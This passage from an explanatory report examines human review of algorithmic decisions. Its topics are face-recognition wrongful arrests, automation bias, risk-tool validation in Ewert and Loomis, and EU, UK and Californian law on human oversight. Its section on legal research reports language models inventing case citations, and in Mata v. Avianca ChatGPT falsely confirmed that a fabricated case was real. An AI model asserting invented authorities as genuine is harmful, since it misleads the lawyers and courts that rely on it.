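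A second officer who is also fooled by one lookalike in five would cut the 89 per cent to about 34, if the two officers' mistakes were independent. If the same faces fool both, the second officer makes no difference. The EU's rule that two people must verify certain biometric matches has the same problem. The second officer usually knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match, which makes independent mistakes even less likely.

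Experiments suggest that one in five is not too pessimistic. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a large collection of passport photos. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, so daily practice alone apparently does not help. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so training can help.

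The National Physical Laboratory states that any correction of bias by operators was outside the scope of its test. Jones (2026), a policing minister, again named the visual checks as a safeguard in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, and said they had always been in place. The test the government published therefore measures the software's errors carefully, but not how well the visual checks catch them.

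Better software may make the operator's job harder. It will tend to remove the wrong matches that look least like the suspect, most of which an operator would have caught anyway, and leave the ones that are harder to spot.

### Two arrests

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that facial recognition software had matched him with CCTV footage of the suspect. Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for almost ten hours.

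Thames Valley Police had made the visual check. The force said the arrest was based on the officers' own assessment that Choudhury matched the man in the footage, although it had also told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both statements could be true if the software found a lookalike and the officers then made the same mistake. According to Choudhury, the officers who came to interview him said they could tell from the footage and his picture that he was not the suspect.

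His photo was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him. They have now taken another photo, which the software could also wrongly match to somebody else.

In the American case, the police mostly failed to check the match. A woman had used fake identity cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the cards through face recognition software, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old in Tennessee. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that their colleagues had also searched for the woman in the banks' surveillance footage.

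Lipps spent nearly six months in jail from July 2025, although part of that time was also for earlier probation violations. Her lawyer then produced bank records supporting her account that she had been in Tennessee, and the charges were dropped. Those records already existed when the detective applied for the warrant. Lipps is suing, and the court has not yet ruled. According to her lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, police in West Fargo had seen the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

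A federal judge in Kentucky has since allowed a similar lawsuit to go ahead. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The plaintiff had been arrested for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank at the time.

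Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests that followed a face recognition match. This count cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many arrests followed a match in total. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of the technology.

### What British police did about the bias

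Police chiefs had known about the results for more than a year before the Home Office published them. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches producing a potential match also fell, from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council lowered the threshold again within weeks.

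At 25,000 searches a month, the stricter setting would have cut the number of searches returning a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. In the laboratory, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 per cent of the correct matches. Most of the lists of possible matches that disappeared may have contained only strangers. Correct matches may also score much lower on street photos than on photos of volunteers, which would support the forces' complaint. Both explanations probably contribute, but the published figures do not separate them.

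The forces' position would be reasonable if reviewers reliably rejected false matches, because a low threshold would then only take up staff time. If reviewers accept many of them, some people will spend a night in a cell, and this will happen to Black and Asian people more often than to white people.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not been told of the bias either. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that the ICO learned of the bias only a week earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

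In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that investigators did not always corroborate a match from these searches before acting on it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. In a Home Office survey of 779 users, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for identification evidence. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. Because 13 per cent of eligible users took part, the figures for all users may be better or worse.

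The inspectors could not say for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Gaps in the records may be part of the reason. Forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces audited the right number, ten audited more, seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

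The Home Office is replacing the software with an algorithm from Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new algorithm can run with high accuracy and no significant demographic differences at some settings. It should produce fewer wrong matches, but a detective will still need to find out where the suspect was.

### Language models and unfamiliar law

A language model writes a legal citation by producing likely text, so the case it cites may not exist. For *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models simple questions about randomly chosen American federal cases. The rate of false answers ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2.

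The models' accuracy varied with the court and the age of the case. They did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts, where most cases begin. Among the appeals courts, they did better on those covering New York and California than on those in the middle of the country. They also made more errors about the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases than about those from the 1950s and 1960s. A lawyer with a recent case in a little-known court was therefore using the model where it was weakest, much like a county using a bail tool built on data from distant places.

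Those models are now obsolete, and they answered without looking up cases. Later legal tools search a database of real cases first. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that 17 to 33 per cent of answers were false or relied on a source that did not support them. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that four AI products scored 74 to 78 per cent on legal research questions, while lawyers scored 69 per cent. The products did worse on questions that involved several jurisdictions.

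### Why lawyers skip a check they could make

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, mostly citations. It had more than 500 decisions by November 2025, and it includes only cases where somebody noticed the invented material.

Looking up a citation is easy but usually turns up nothing wrong. Suppose one citation in 200 is fake, a brief has 20 citations, and each takes five minutes to check. The lawyer spends 100 minutes on every brief and finds no fakes in about nine briefs out of ten. Finding one fake takes nearly 17 hours of checking on average. A lawyer who stops checking will usually face no consequences for a while, which strengthens automation bias.

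Sharing the work can make checking less reliable, because each person may assume that another has done it. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer defending Alabama's prison system used ChatGPT to add citations to a colleague's draft, and nobody looked them up before filing. The judge thought fines were not deterring lawyers, so she removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. Fargo's detectives had made a similar mistake when they assumed that somebody else had searched for the woman in the footage.

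Some lawyers check citations by asking the same model that produced them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first of these cases to become widely known, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a fake case it had generated was real, and the answer was yes. This check has the same weakness as a review by a second officer who is fooled by the same face. A legal database is a much better check because its errors are unrelated to the model's.

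Judges have missed fake citations too. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, and the trial judge signed it. The appeals court threw the order out and fined the lawyer $2,500.

### Real cases with the wrong holding

Searching for a case name may take five minutes, but it shows only that the case exists. Someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument, which may take an hour, and then check that no later court has overruled it.

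In 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion after lawyers pointed out that it misstated the outcomes of real cases and contained quotations that did not appear in them. He later told a Senate committee chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. Checking only that the cases existed would not have caught these errors.

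Tools that search a database will make this kind of error relatively more common, because they mostly cite real cases. The search returns cases similar to the lawyer's question, so a wrong one will often have similar facts and use the same legal terms. The resemblance may fool a lawyer who skims the case, as a similar face fools an operator. Unlike the operator, the lawyer can settle the question by reading the rest of the case.

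## Legal duties to test a model on the people it judges

A lawyer can check a citation without help, but an agency has to test a risk score, because the test requires data on local outcomes. An agency that already uses a tool has little incentive to test it, since testing costs money and might show that past decisions were wrong. The supreme courts of Canada and Wisconsin have both ruled on tools that nobody had tested on the people being scored. The Canadian court found that the prison service had broken the law, while the Wisconsin court let judges keep using the tool before it as long as a written warning came with it.

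### Five tools and a Métis prisoner

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences when he challenged five tools that the federal prison service had used on him. One is a psychopathy checklist, and the other four estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The service considered some of the results when it set his security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

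According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Ewert first complained about the federal prison service's assessment tools in April 2000. The service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint because it was reviewing the tools. The federal courts dismissed his first case in 2007 and 2008, partly because that review was still under way. When a judge tried the matter in 2015, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review.

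Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this covers only record-keeping, so the service had to record Ewert's scores correctly but did not have to check whether they were valid. It also argued that an actuarial score can predict well or badly but can't be accurate or inaccurate. Seven of the nine judges rejected both arguments. In their view, a score is information about a prisoner, and keeping it accurate means relying on scores that predict well. The government had praised the tools because they can be scientifically validated, and the majority took this as another reason to require validation. The two dissenting judges accepted the record-keeping argument.

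The majority also rejected the lower court's requirement that Ewert show the tools gave, or probably gave, false results for Indigenous people. He could not show this, because nobody had done the research. Even his own expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, could say only that some cultural bias was likely and that it might be tolerable or profound. Under the lower court's rule, an agency could protect itself by never testing its tools. The majority instead asked whether the service had taken reasonable steps. A prisoner may still need to show some reason for doubt, but the service had known of such reasons since 2000. It had also tested other tools on Indigenous prisoners and stopped using them.

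The missing research supported Ewert's claim under the statute, but it also left him without the evidence he needed for his two constitutional claims, which both failed. To prove that the service was acting arbitrarily, he had to show that the tools had no rational connection to predicting risk. To prove discrimination, he needed evidence that they overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners.

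His remedy was a declaration that the service had breached its duty. The declaration did not cancel any decision about him, and he would have to challenge each one in a new case. The court also did not restore the trial judge's order barring the service from using the results on him. To keep the tools, the service had at least to research whether, and by how much, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the answer, it might then have to drop the tools or change how it used them. The judgment set no deadline. The court's plain-language *Case in Brief* (2018) goes further than the judgment, stating that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners.

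### What the Canadian authorities tested afterwards

The most direct response came from the federal department Public Safety Canada. Its *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a 2019 study of Static-99R, a version of one of Ewert's five tools, and of the related Static-2002R. The study's sample was men convicted of sexual crimes whom the authorities had already classed as high in risk or need.

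| | Indigenous men: AUC | White men: AUC | Predicted rates for Indigenous men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | 0.66 (375 men) | 0.72 (848 men) | Close to the actual rates |
| Static-2002R | 0.61 (101 men) | 0.72 (416 men) | Too high |

The department concluded that there is enough evidence to use Static-99R for Indigenous men, but not Static-2002R. Static-99R's good calibration matters because Ewert's main fear was that the tools overstated his risk. The difference in how well the two tools rank Indigenous men is much less certain. If about 20 of the 101 Indigenous men reoffended, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.14 around Static-2002R's 0.61, so the tool might rank Indigenous men as well as it ranks white men, or no better than chance. One of the three researchers, R. K. Hanson, had helped to develop Static-99, so an independent test would be useful.

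The prison service has mostly reported on tools other than Ewert's five. The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) describes 2023 studies of one of these, the Custody Rating Scale, which helps to decide a new prisoner's security level. The service's own researchers, advised by a panel of outside academics, found that the scale made valid predictions for Indigenous men and women. *Criminal risk index validation for Indigenous and non-Indigenous men*, by Motiuk and Vuong, examines another measure, built from 38 indicators of criminal history. The service was also developing guidance to help staff consider a prisoner's Indigenous social history when setting a security level.

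This falls short of a reform recommendation for 2019–20, reproduced by Indigenous Watchdog, that the service hire independent experts to test every tool it used on Indigenous prisoners. In the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024), the prison ombudsman asked the service to communicate its progress better. The service published its overview after that request, six years after the judgment and 24 years after Ewert's first complaint.

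British Columbia's probation officers do not work for the federal service, and the province tested its own tool separately for Indigenous people. The Government of British Columbia's *RREV Issue #16* reports that the tool predicted reoffending well for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. It also found that some officers recorded a problem only if they thought it had contributed to the crime, while others recorded it whenever it was present. This difference changes what a score means, but a test limited to outcomes would not have revealed it.

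### A warning instead of a test in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

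Wisconsin's prison department chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that nobody had yet completed a validation on a Wisconsin population. Results from other states were mixed, so Wisconsin could not tell from them how the tool would perform on its own population. New York had tested it and was satisfied. In California, researchers found no sound evidence in 2007 that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there called it reliable, although only the general score met the usual standard of 0.70, and the violence score did not.

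Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check a score whose formula the company kept secret. The court agreed that he had this right and replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how many times police had arrested him, and could argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong. But a score can be inaccurate for people in Wisconsin even when every answer is correct. The court's reply is close to the record-keeping argument that the Canadian majority rejected two years later.

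The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written cautions:

- The company keeps the weights secret.
- Scores identify high-risk groups and cannot pick out a high-risk individual.
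- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Its developers designed it for prison and probation staff and did not intend it for sentencing.

The trial judge had not seen most of these cautions. The court upheld the sentence anyway, because the judge said at a later hearing that he would have given the same one without the score. The justices had trouble understanding the tool. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. The court had refused to accept a brief from the company that made COMPAS.

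### Whether a warning can replace a validation

Suppose that in a tool's national sample, 40 per cent of all offenders reoffend, and 60 per cent of those with a certain score do. A Wisconsin judge sees that score and the caution that nobody has validated the tool there. Any of the following could be true:

| Situation in Wisconsin | Share of people with this score who reoffend |
|---|---|
| Same as the national sample | 60% |
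| Only 20% of all offenders reoffend, and the tool ranks them as well as before | 36% |
| 60% of all offenders reoffend, and the tool ranks them as well as before | 77% |
| 40% of all offenders reoffend, and the score is unrelated to who does | 40% |

The warning is the same in every row. A judge who has no idea which row is true might reasonably keep an estimate near 60 per cent and make the same decision as before. She might instead give the score less weight, but she can't work out from the warning how much less, and it would be a mistake if the first row were true. With a validation, she could identify the true row, or at least rule some out.

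The court expected the cautions to help judges "better assess the accuracy" of a score. In the experiment described earlier, people moved closer to a model's prediction when they saw how uncertain it was. That result gives little reason to share the court's expectation, although the participants were not judges.

The court also relied on judges to use their discretion, much as prison staff should disregard a score that is inconsistent with other factors. Discretion works when a score conflicts with the file, but COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history, which the judge has already read. Loomis's report listed 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge said the high score "reinforced" his view of Loomis's record, but the score came largely from that record, so he may have counted the record twice. The score would probably have matched his view whether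 or not COMPAS was accurate in Wisconsin.

Some of the other cautions are more useful, because a judge can act on them without any data. If a tool was not designed to set the length of a sentence, she can leave the score out of that decision. The caution about validation may also help a defence lawyer argue against a high score, but it doesn't require anyone to carry out the study. The court wrote that places using such tools must be able to monitor their accuracy, but it set no date for a Wisconsin test and said only that the warning should change if someone did one. Until then, courts could go on using the tool and printing the warning.

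### A county test under California's SB 36

California's Senate Bill 36 requires agencies to validate their pretrial tools. Yolo County uses a tool from the Ohio Risk Assessment System, with seven questions on topics such as past missed hearings, employment and drug use. The county tested it on local defendants in 2021 and later hired consultants to test it again. RDA Consulting's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (2024) followed 729 people for three months after their release. It counted a missed hearing, a new offence or the court's withdrawal of release as a failure.

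| Risk level | People released | Failed within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 136 | 8.8% |
| Moderate | 273 | 23.4% |
| High | 320 | 47.8% |

A judge in Yolo who sees "high risk" can therefore know that about half of the people released with that label failed. Wisconsin judges could not have learned such a rate from the warning. The AUC in Yolo was 0.72, a good result that could not have been assumed, since the AUC of a probation tool from the same Ohio system had fallen to 0.59 in Indiana.

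RDA Consulting calls a figure of 0.72 "excellent", on a scale where that label starts at 0.71. The researchers who tested the PSA in New Mexico would have called it "good". A duty to validate means little if the tester can choose the pass mark, although Yolo's figures are respectable on either scale.

Like similar studies, this one has no outcomes for people whom judges detained. They detained 893 of the 1,622 people who could have been included, so the failure rate if everyone had been released could be anywhere from 14 to 69 per cent. This gap is less worrying because the county has outcomes for many people whom a stricter court would have jailed. In cases with records of both the probation department's recommendation and the judge's decision, 104 of the 161 people released had been released against the recommendation. Some of these disagreements arose because state law stops the department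 from recommending release for certain serious charges before a public hearing.

Some failures also depend on how the court treated people. Only a defendant with an electronic tag can break the rules about wearing it. If judges more often tag people the tool rates as high-risk, more of those people will fail by breaking these rules, and the tool will look more accurate.

The county also wanted to find any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. But the sample has only 120 Black defendants, and if they failed at the average rate, the margin of error on the tool's AUC for them would be about ±0.10. Finding no significant difference between groups would therefore be weak evidence that the tool works equally well for each. A small county could combine several years of records or share data with its neighbours, but this could hide a recent change or a local problem.

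### Representative data under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main duty on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and supplies it to others. The duty covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many uses in policing, courts and essential services. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The amendment did not change the two most relevant paragraphs.

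Article 10(3) requires training and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Where applicable, the data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom officials will use the system. Article 10(4) adds that the data must "take into account" the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose requires. The Commission's summary uses the word "reflect", which sounds stricter, but the summary is not legally binding. A provider with no Portuguese records might claim to have taken Portugal into account by adjusting some Dutch records to allow for differences in Portugal.

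Under Article 42(1) of the Act as adopted in 2024, a system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if its provider trained and tested it on data "reflecting" the setting where it will be used. A provider without such data has to show that it complies some other way. The presumption covers only Article 10(4), so it does not establish that the system is accurate.

Representative data can still produce an inaccurate tool. STRONG-R's developers matched Washington records to Tennessee's, and a regulator might well have accepted the matched records as representative. Yet the tool regained most of its lost accuracy only when the developers had Tennessee outcomes. Article 10 would do more for accuracy if regulators read "representative" to cover both who is in the data and how often people with the same history have the outcome the tool predicts.

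Some less noticed duties in Article 10(2) are well suited to the problems of imported tools. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data measure, so a provider that uses arrest as a proxy for crime should have to explain that choice. They must identify gaps in the data and say how to address them. They must also check for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a child protection agency's visits supply the records for its next model.

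The deployer, meaning the court or agency that uses the system, has a narrower duty about data. Article 26(4), also as adopted in 2024, requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. In the county with no bus, the court could fully meet this duty and enter only correct facts about a defendant, and the score would still be wrong because the problem is in the outcomes.

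A provider cannot avoid these duties by adding a reviewer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Article 14 separately requires human oversight. The guidelines are not binding, but national regulators will probably follow them.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as risk scores, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

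### After a bad result

| | Who must act | Tested on whom | How often | Standard | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ewert* | Prison service | Indigenous prisoners | No interval set | All reasonable steps towards accuracy | Service may have to stop or change its use |
| *Loomis* | Whoever prepares the report must include the warning | Nobody, until someone does a Wisconsin study | No date set | None set | The warning changes |
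| SB 36 | Agency using the tool | Local defendants | Regularly (Yolo in 2021 and 2024) | Accuracy and bias | The public can read the study |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Provider | Data suited to the intended setting | No interval set | "Sufficiently representative" data | Provider must address gaps and bias |

California's approach comes closest to what a judge needs, because the agency has to test the finished tool on its own defendants and repeat the test. The agency has to publish a bad result, but it doesn't have to stop using the tool. *Ewert* is stronger on that point, since the prison service may have to drop a tool that fails, but it took one prisoner 18 years to establish the duty, and it binds only the federal service.

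A fixed pass mark would make these duties easier to enforce, but choosing one is hard. A model with an AUC of 0.65 may be useful only where judges would do worse without it. Calibration is easier to regulate, because whether a model's probabilities are correct doesn't depend on how well judges would do without it.

Correcting the tool does not correct the decisions officials have already made with it. Ewert won in the Supreme Court but still had to start a new case to challenge any of the decisions made about him. Loomis's sentence stood because the judge said the score had made no difference.

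## What the law asks of human review, and what review excuses

Wisconsin's judges could keep using an untested tool partly because they still made the sentencing decision. Lawmakers give human reviewers a legal role in two main ways. A law can require anyone who runs a certain kind of system to have a person oversee it, or it can exempt decisions from a stricter rule when a person takes part in them.

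The law can require human review in addition to other safeguards or accept it in place of them, and the difference matters most when reviewers are bad at finding errors. Suppose a lender must test its credit model and also have staff review the scores. If the staff approve every score, the test still protects applicants. If the law instead excuses the lender from testing because staff review the scores, careless review leaves applicants with no protection.

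### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes review a duty for high-risk systems. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
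- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much (the article uses the term "automation bias")
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

An agency can easily give its staff the power to override or stop a tool. Monitoring for unexpected performance is much harder, but it is the requirement most likely to reveal that a tool has lost accuracy in a new population. A caseworker who sees one score at a time will rarely notice anything unexpected, since even the judge in the earlier example needed about 190 outcomes to detect a badly calibrated score.

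If regulators read this requirement strictly, a provider would have to build in a way to collect local outcomes and show them to the overseer. But the article does not mention outcomes, and a provider might claim that a manual describing the tool's limits is enough. The overseer also does not have to be the person who decides each case. An agency could give the job to an analyst who compares predicted and actual rates every month, which would work much better for a badly calibrated tool than asking caseworkers to watch for miscalibration.

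Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If "separately" means that the second person must not know the first one's answer, the rule removes one reason for them to make the same mistake, though the same lookalike could still fool them both.

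EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A football club that used such software to find banned fans, where the law allowed it, would need two people to confirm a match. The police outside the ground might need only one, even though a false match by them could lead to an arrest rather than a missed game.

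### Who has to counter automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say that the Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They question the decision to name only automation bias. People can also trust an algorithm too little, even when it is more accurate than they are. The mid-Atlantic bail judges overrode a good tool too often, so a warning against relying on it might have made their decisions worse.

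Their main objection is that the Act gives the duty to the provider, even though the agency using the tool controls many of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the agency decides how many cases each person reviews, how much training they get and whether anyone checks their work. If one agency allows 15 minutes for each file and another allows two, the same warning on the same screen will probably have very different effects.

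A separate article requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that an agency must counter the bias as far as it controls the causes. Their reading is sensible, but it is not settled law.

They also expect some providers to treat the duty as met by a printed notice, like the cautions on a COMPAS report in Wisconsin. They reject this because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider could instead fill the screen with doubts about its own tool. Reviewers would then override the tool more often, which would protect the provider from being accused of encouraging automation bias. The wrong overrides would harm the agency and the people it judges.

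Breaches will be hard to prove. If a caseworker accepts one wrong score, nobody can tell from that decision whether she deferred to the tool or had her own reasons to agree. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at evidence such as the time stamps on decisions. A reviewer who approved 200 files in an hour, for example, spent an average of 18 seconds on each.

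Experts also need to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. An employer then interviews four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which misses the provider's target, but interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law generally doesn't decide such cases by a fixed percentage, so an overseer who accepted the result might have been biased or might have made a reasonable judgment about a very small sample.

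### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions therefore require human involvement unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A separate directive places similar limits on police and other criminal law enforcement agencies.

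If "solely" is read literally, an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it is still unclear exactly how much involvement is required, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a person really made the decision.

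In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

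The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would have had no reliable way to get the score explained, because the lender usually could not explain it and SCHUFA would not have had to.

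On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a decision can count as automated even if an employee has real power to decide differently. They conclude that an organisation could meet every oversight requirement in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

*SCHUFA* makes it harder to escape the rules on automated decisions by appointing a nominal reviewer, but the court did not say how much a decision must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. The obvious evidence is how often reviewers depart from the score, but that is as ambiguous here as it was in Catalonia's prisons.

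An organisation worried about this might tell its staff to override more often. If the tool is good and the staff can't tell which recommendations are wrong, the extra overrides would strengthen the evidence of human involvement but make decisions worse. Courts would do better to ask what reviewers looked at besides the recommendation, how long they spent and whether they had any information that the tool lacked.

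### Pending changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, the proposal could have made it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. A bank might then have been able to rely on the contract exception even if an employee could have decided the loan. A draft compromise among the member states left Article 22 as it was.

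The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The earlier draft is an imperfect guide to that position. For example, the draft dropped the Commission's new definition of scientific research, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the agreed position supports a definition. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) says that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, and the two sides will then negotiate. Until they agree on a new law, the current Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* judgment apply.

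### Human involvement in Britain, California and American medicine

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

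The Act also relaxes the general restriction on solely automated decisions, while keeping tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, the organisation's main duty is to provide safeguards. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and give them access to human intervention. These particular safeguards do not apply if a reviewer was meaningfully involved from the start.

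California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, including those about loans, housing and jobs. Businesses already using such technology must comply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply to a business if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

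An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which would have brought the Californian rules closer to *SCHUFA*, but the agency dropped that part. The employment rules from California's civil rights regulator are broader and cover systems that only help a person decide. A Californian employer could therefore use a reviewer to avoid the privacy rules on automated decisions and still have to follow the employment rules.

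American medical law has a similar condition. Some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA also said it does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

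The exclusion makes sense for software that applies a published treatment guideline, because a doctor can look up the guideline. It makes less sense for a statistical model. Suppose a program recommends a drug because a patient is 70 and has high blood pressure. The doctor can confirm both facts and knows why they matter, but she can't tell from the program's reasons whether a threshold set on patients elsewhere is right for hers. A test on her hospital's records might show whether it is.

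| Rule | Human involvement that counts | What the organisation then avoids |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after *SCHUFA* | A person decides without drawing strongly on the score | Limits on automated decisions |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement, considering the role of profiling | Specific safeguards for automated decisions |
| California's privacy rules | A reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | Duties such as giving notice and, in many cases, an opt-out |
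| US clinical software exclusion | A clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation | Regulation of the software as a medical device |

None of these tests requires evidence that reviewers find errors. California's is the most specific about what the reviewer must do, but the weaker mid-Atlantic judges could probably have passed it. They had the authority to decide and looked at information beyond the score, but they used that information badly.

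### Why a reviewer does not change a system's risk class

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this is because involvement cannot change the system's purpose or area of use. A provider also can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a tool into parts whose combined output materially influences a decision about someone.

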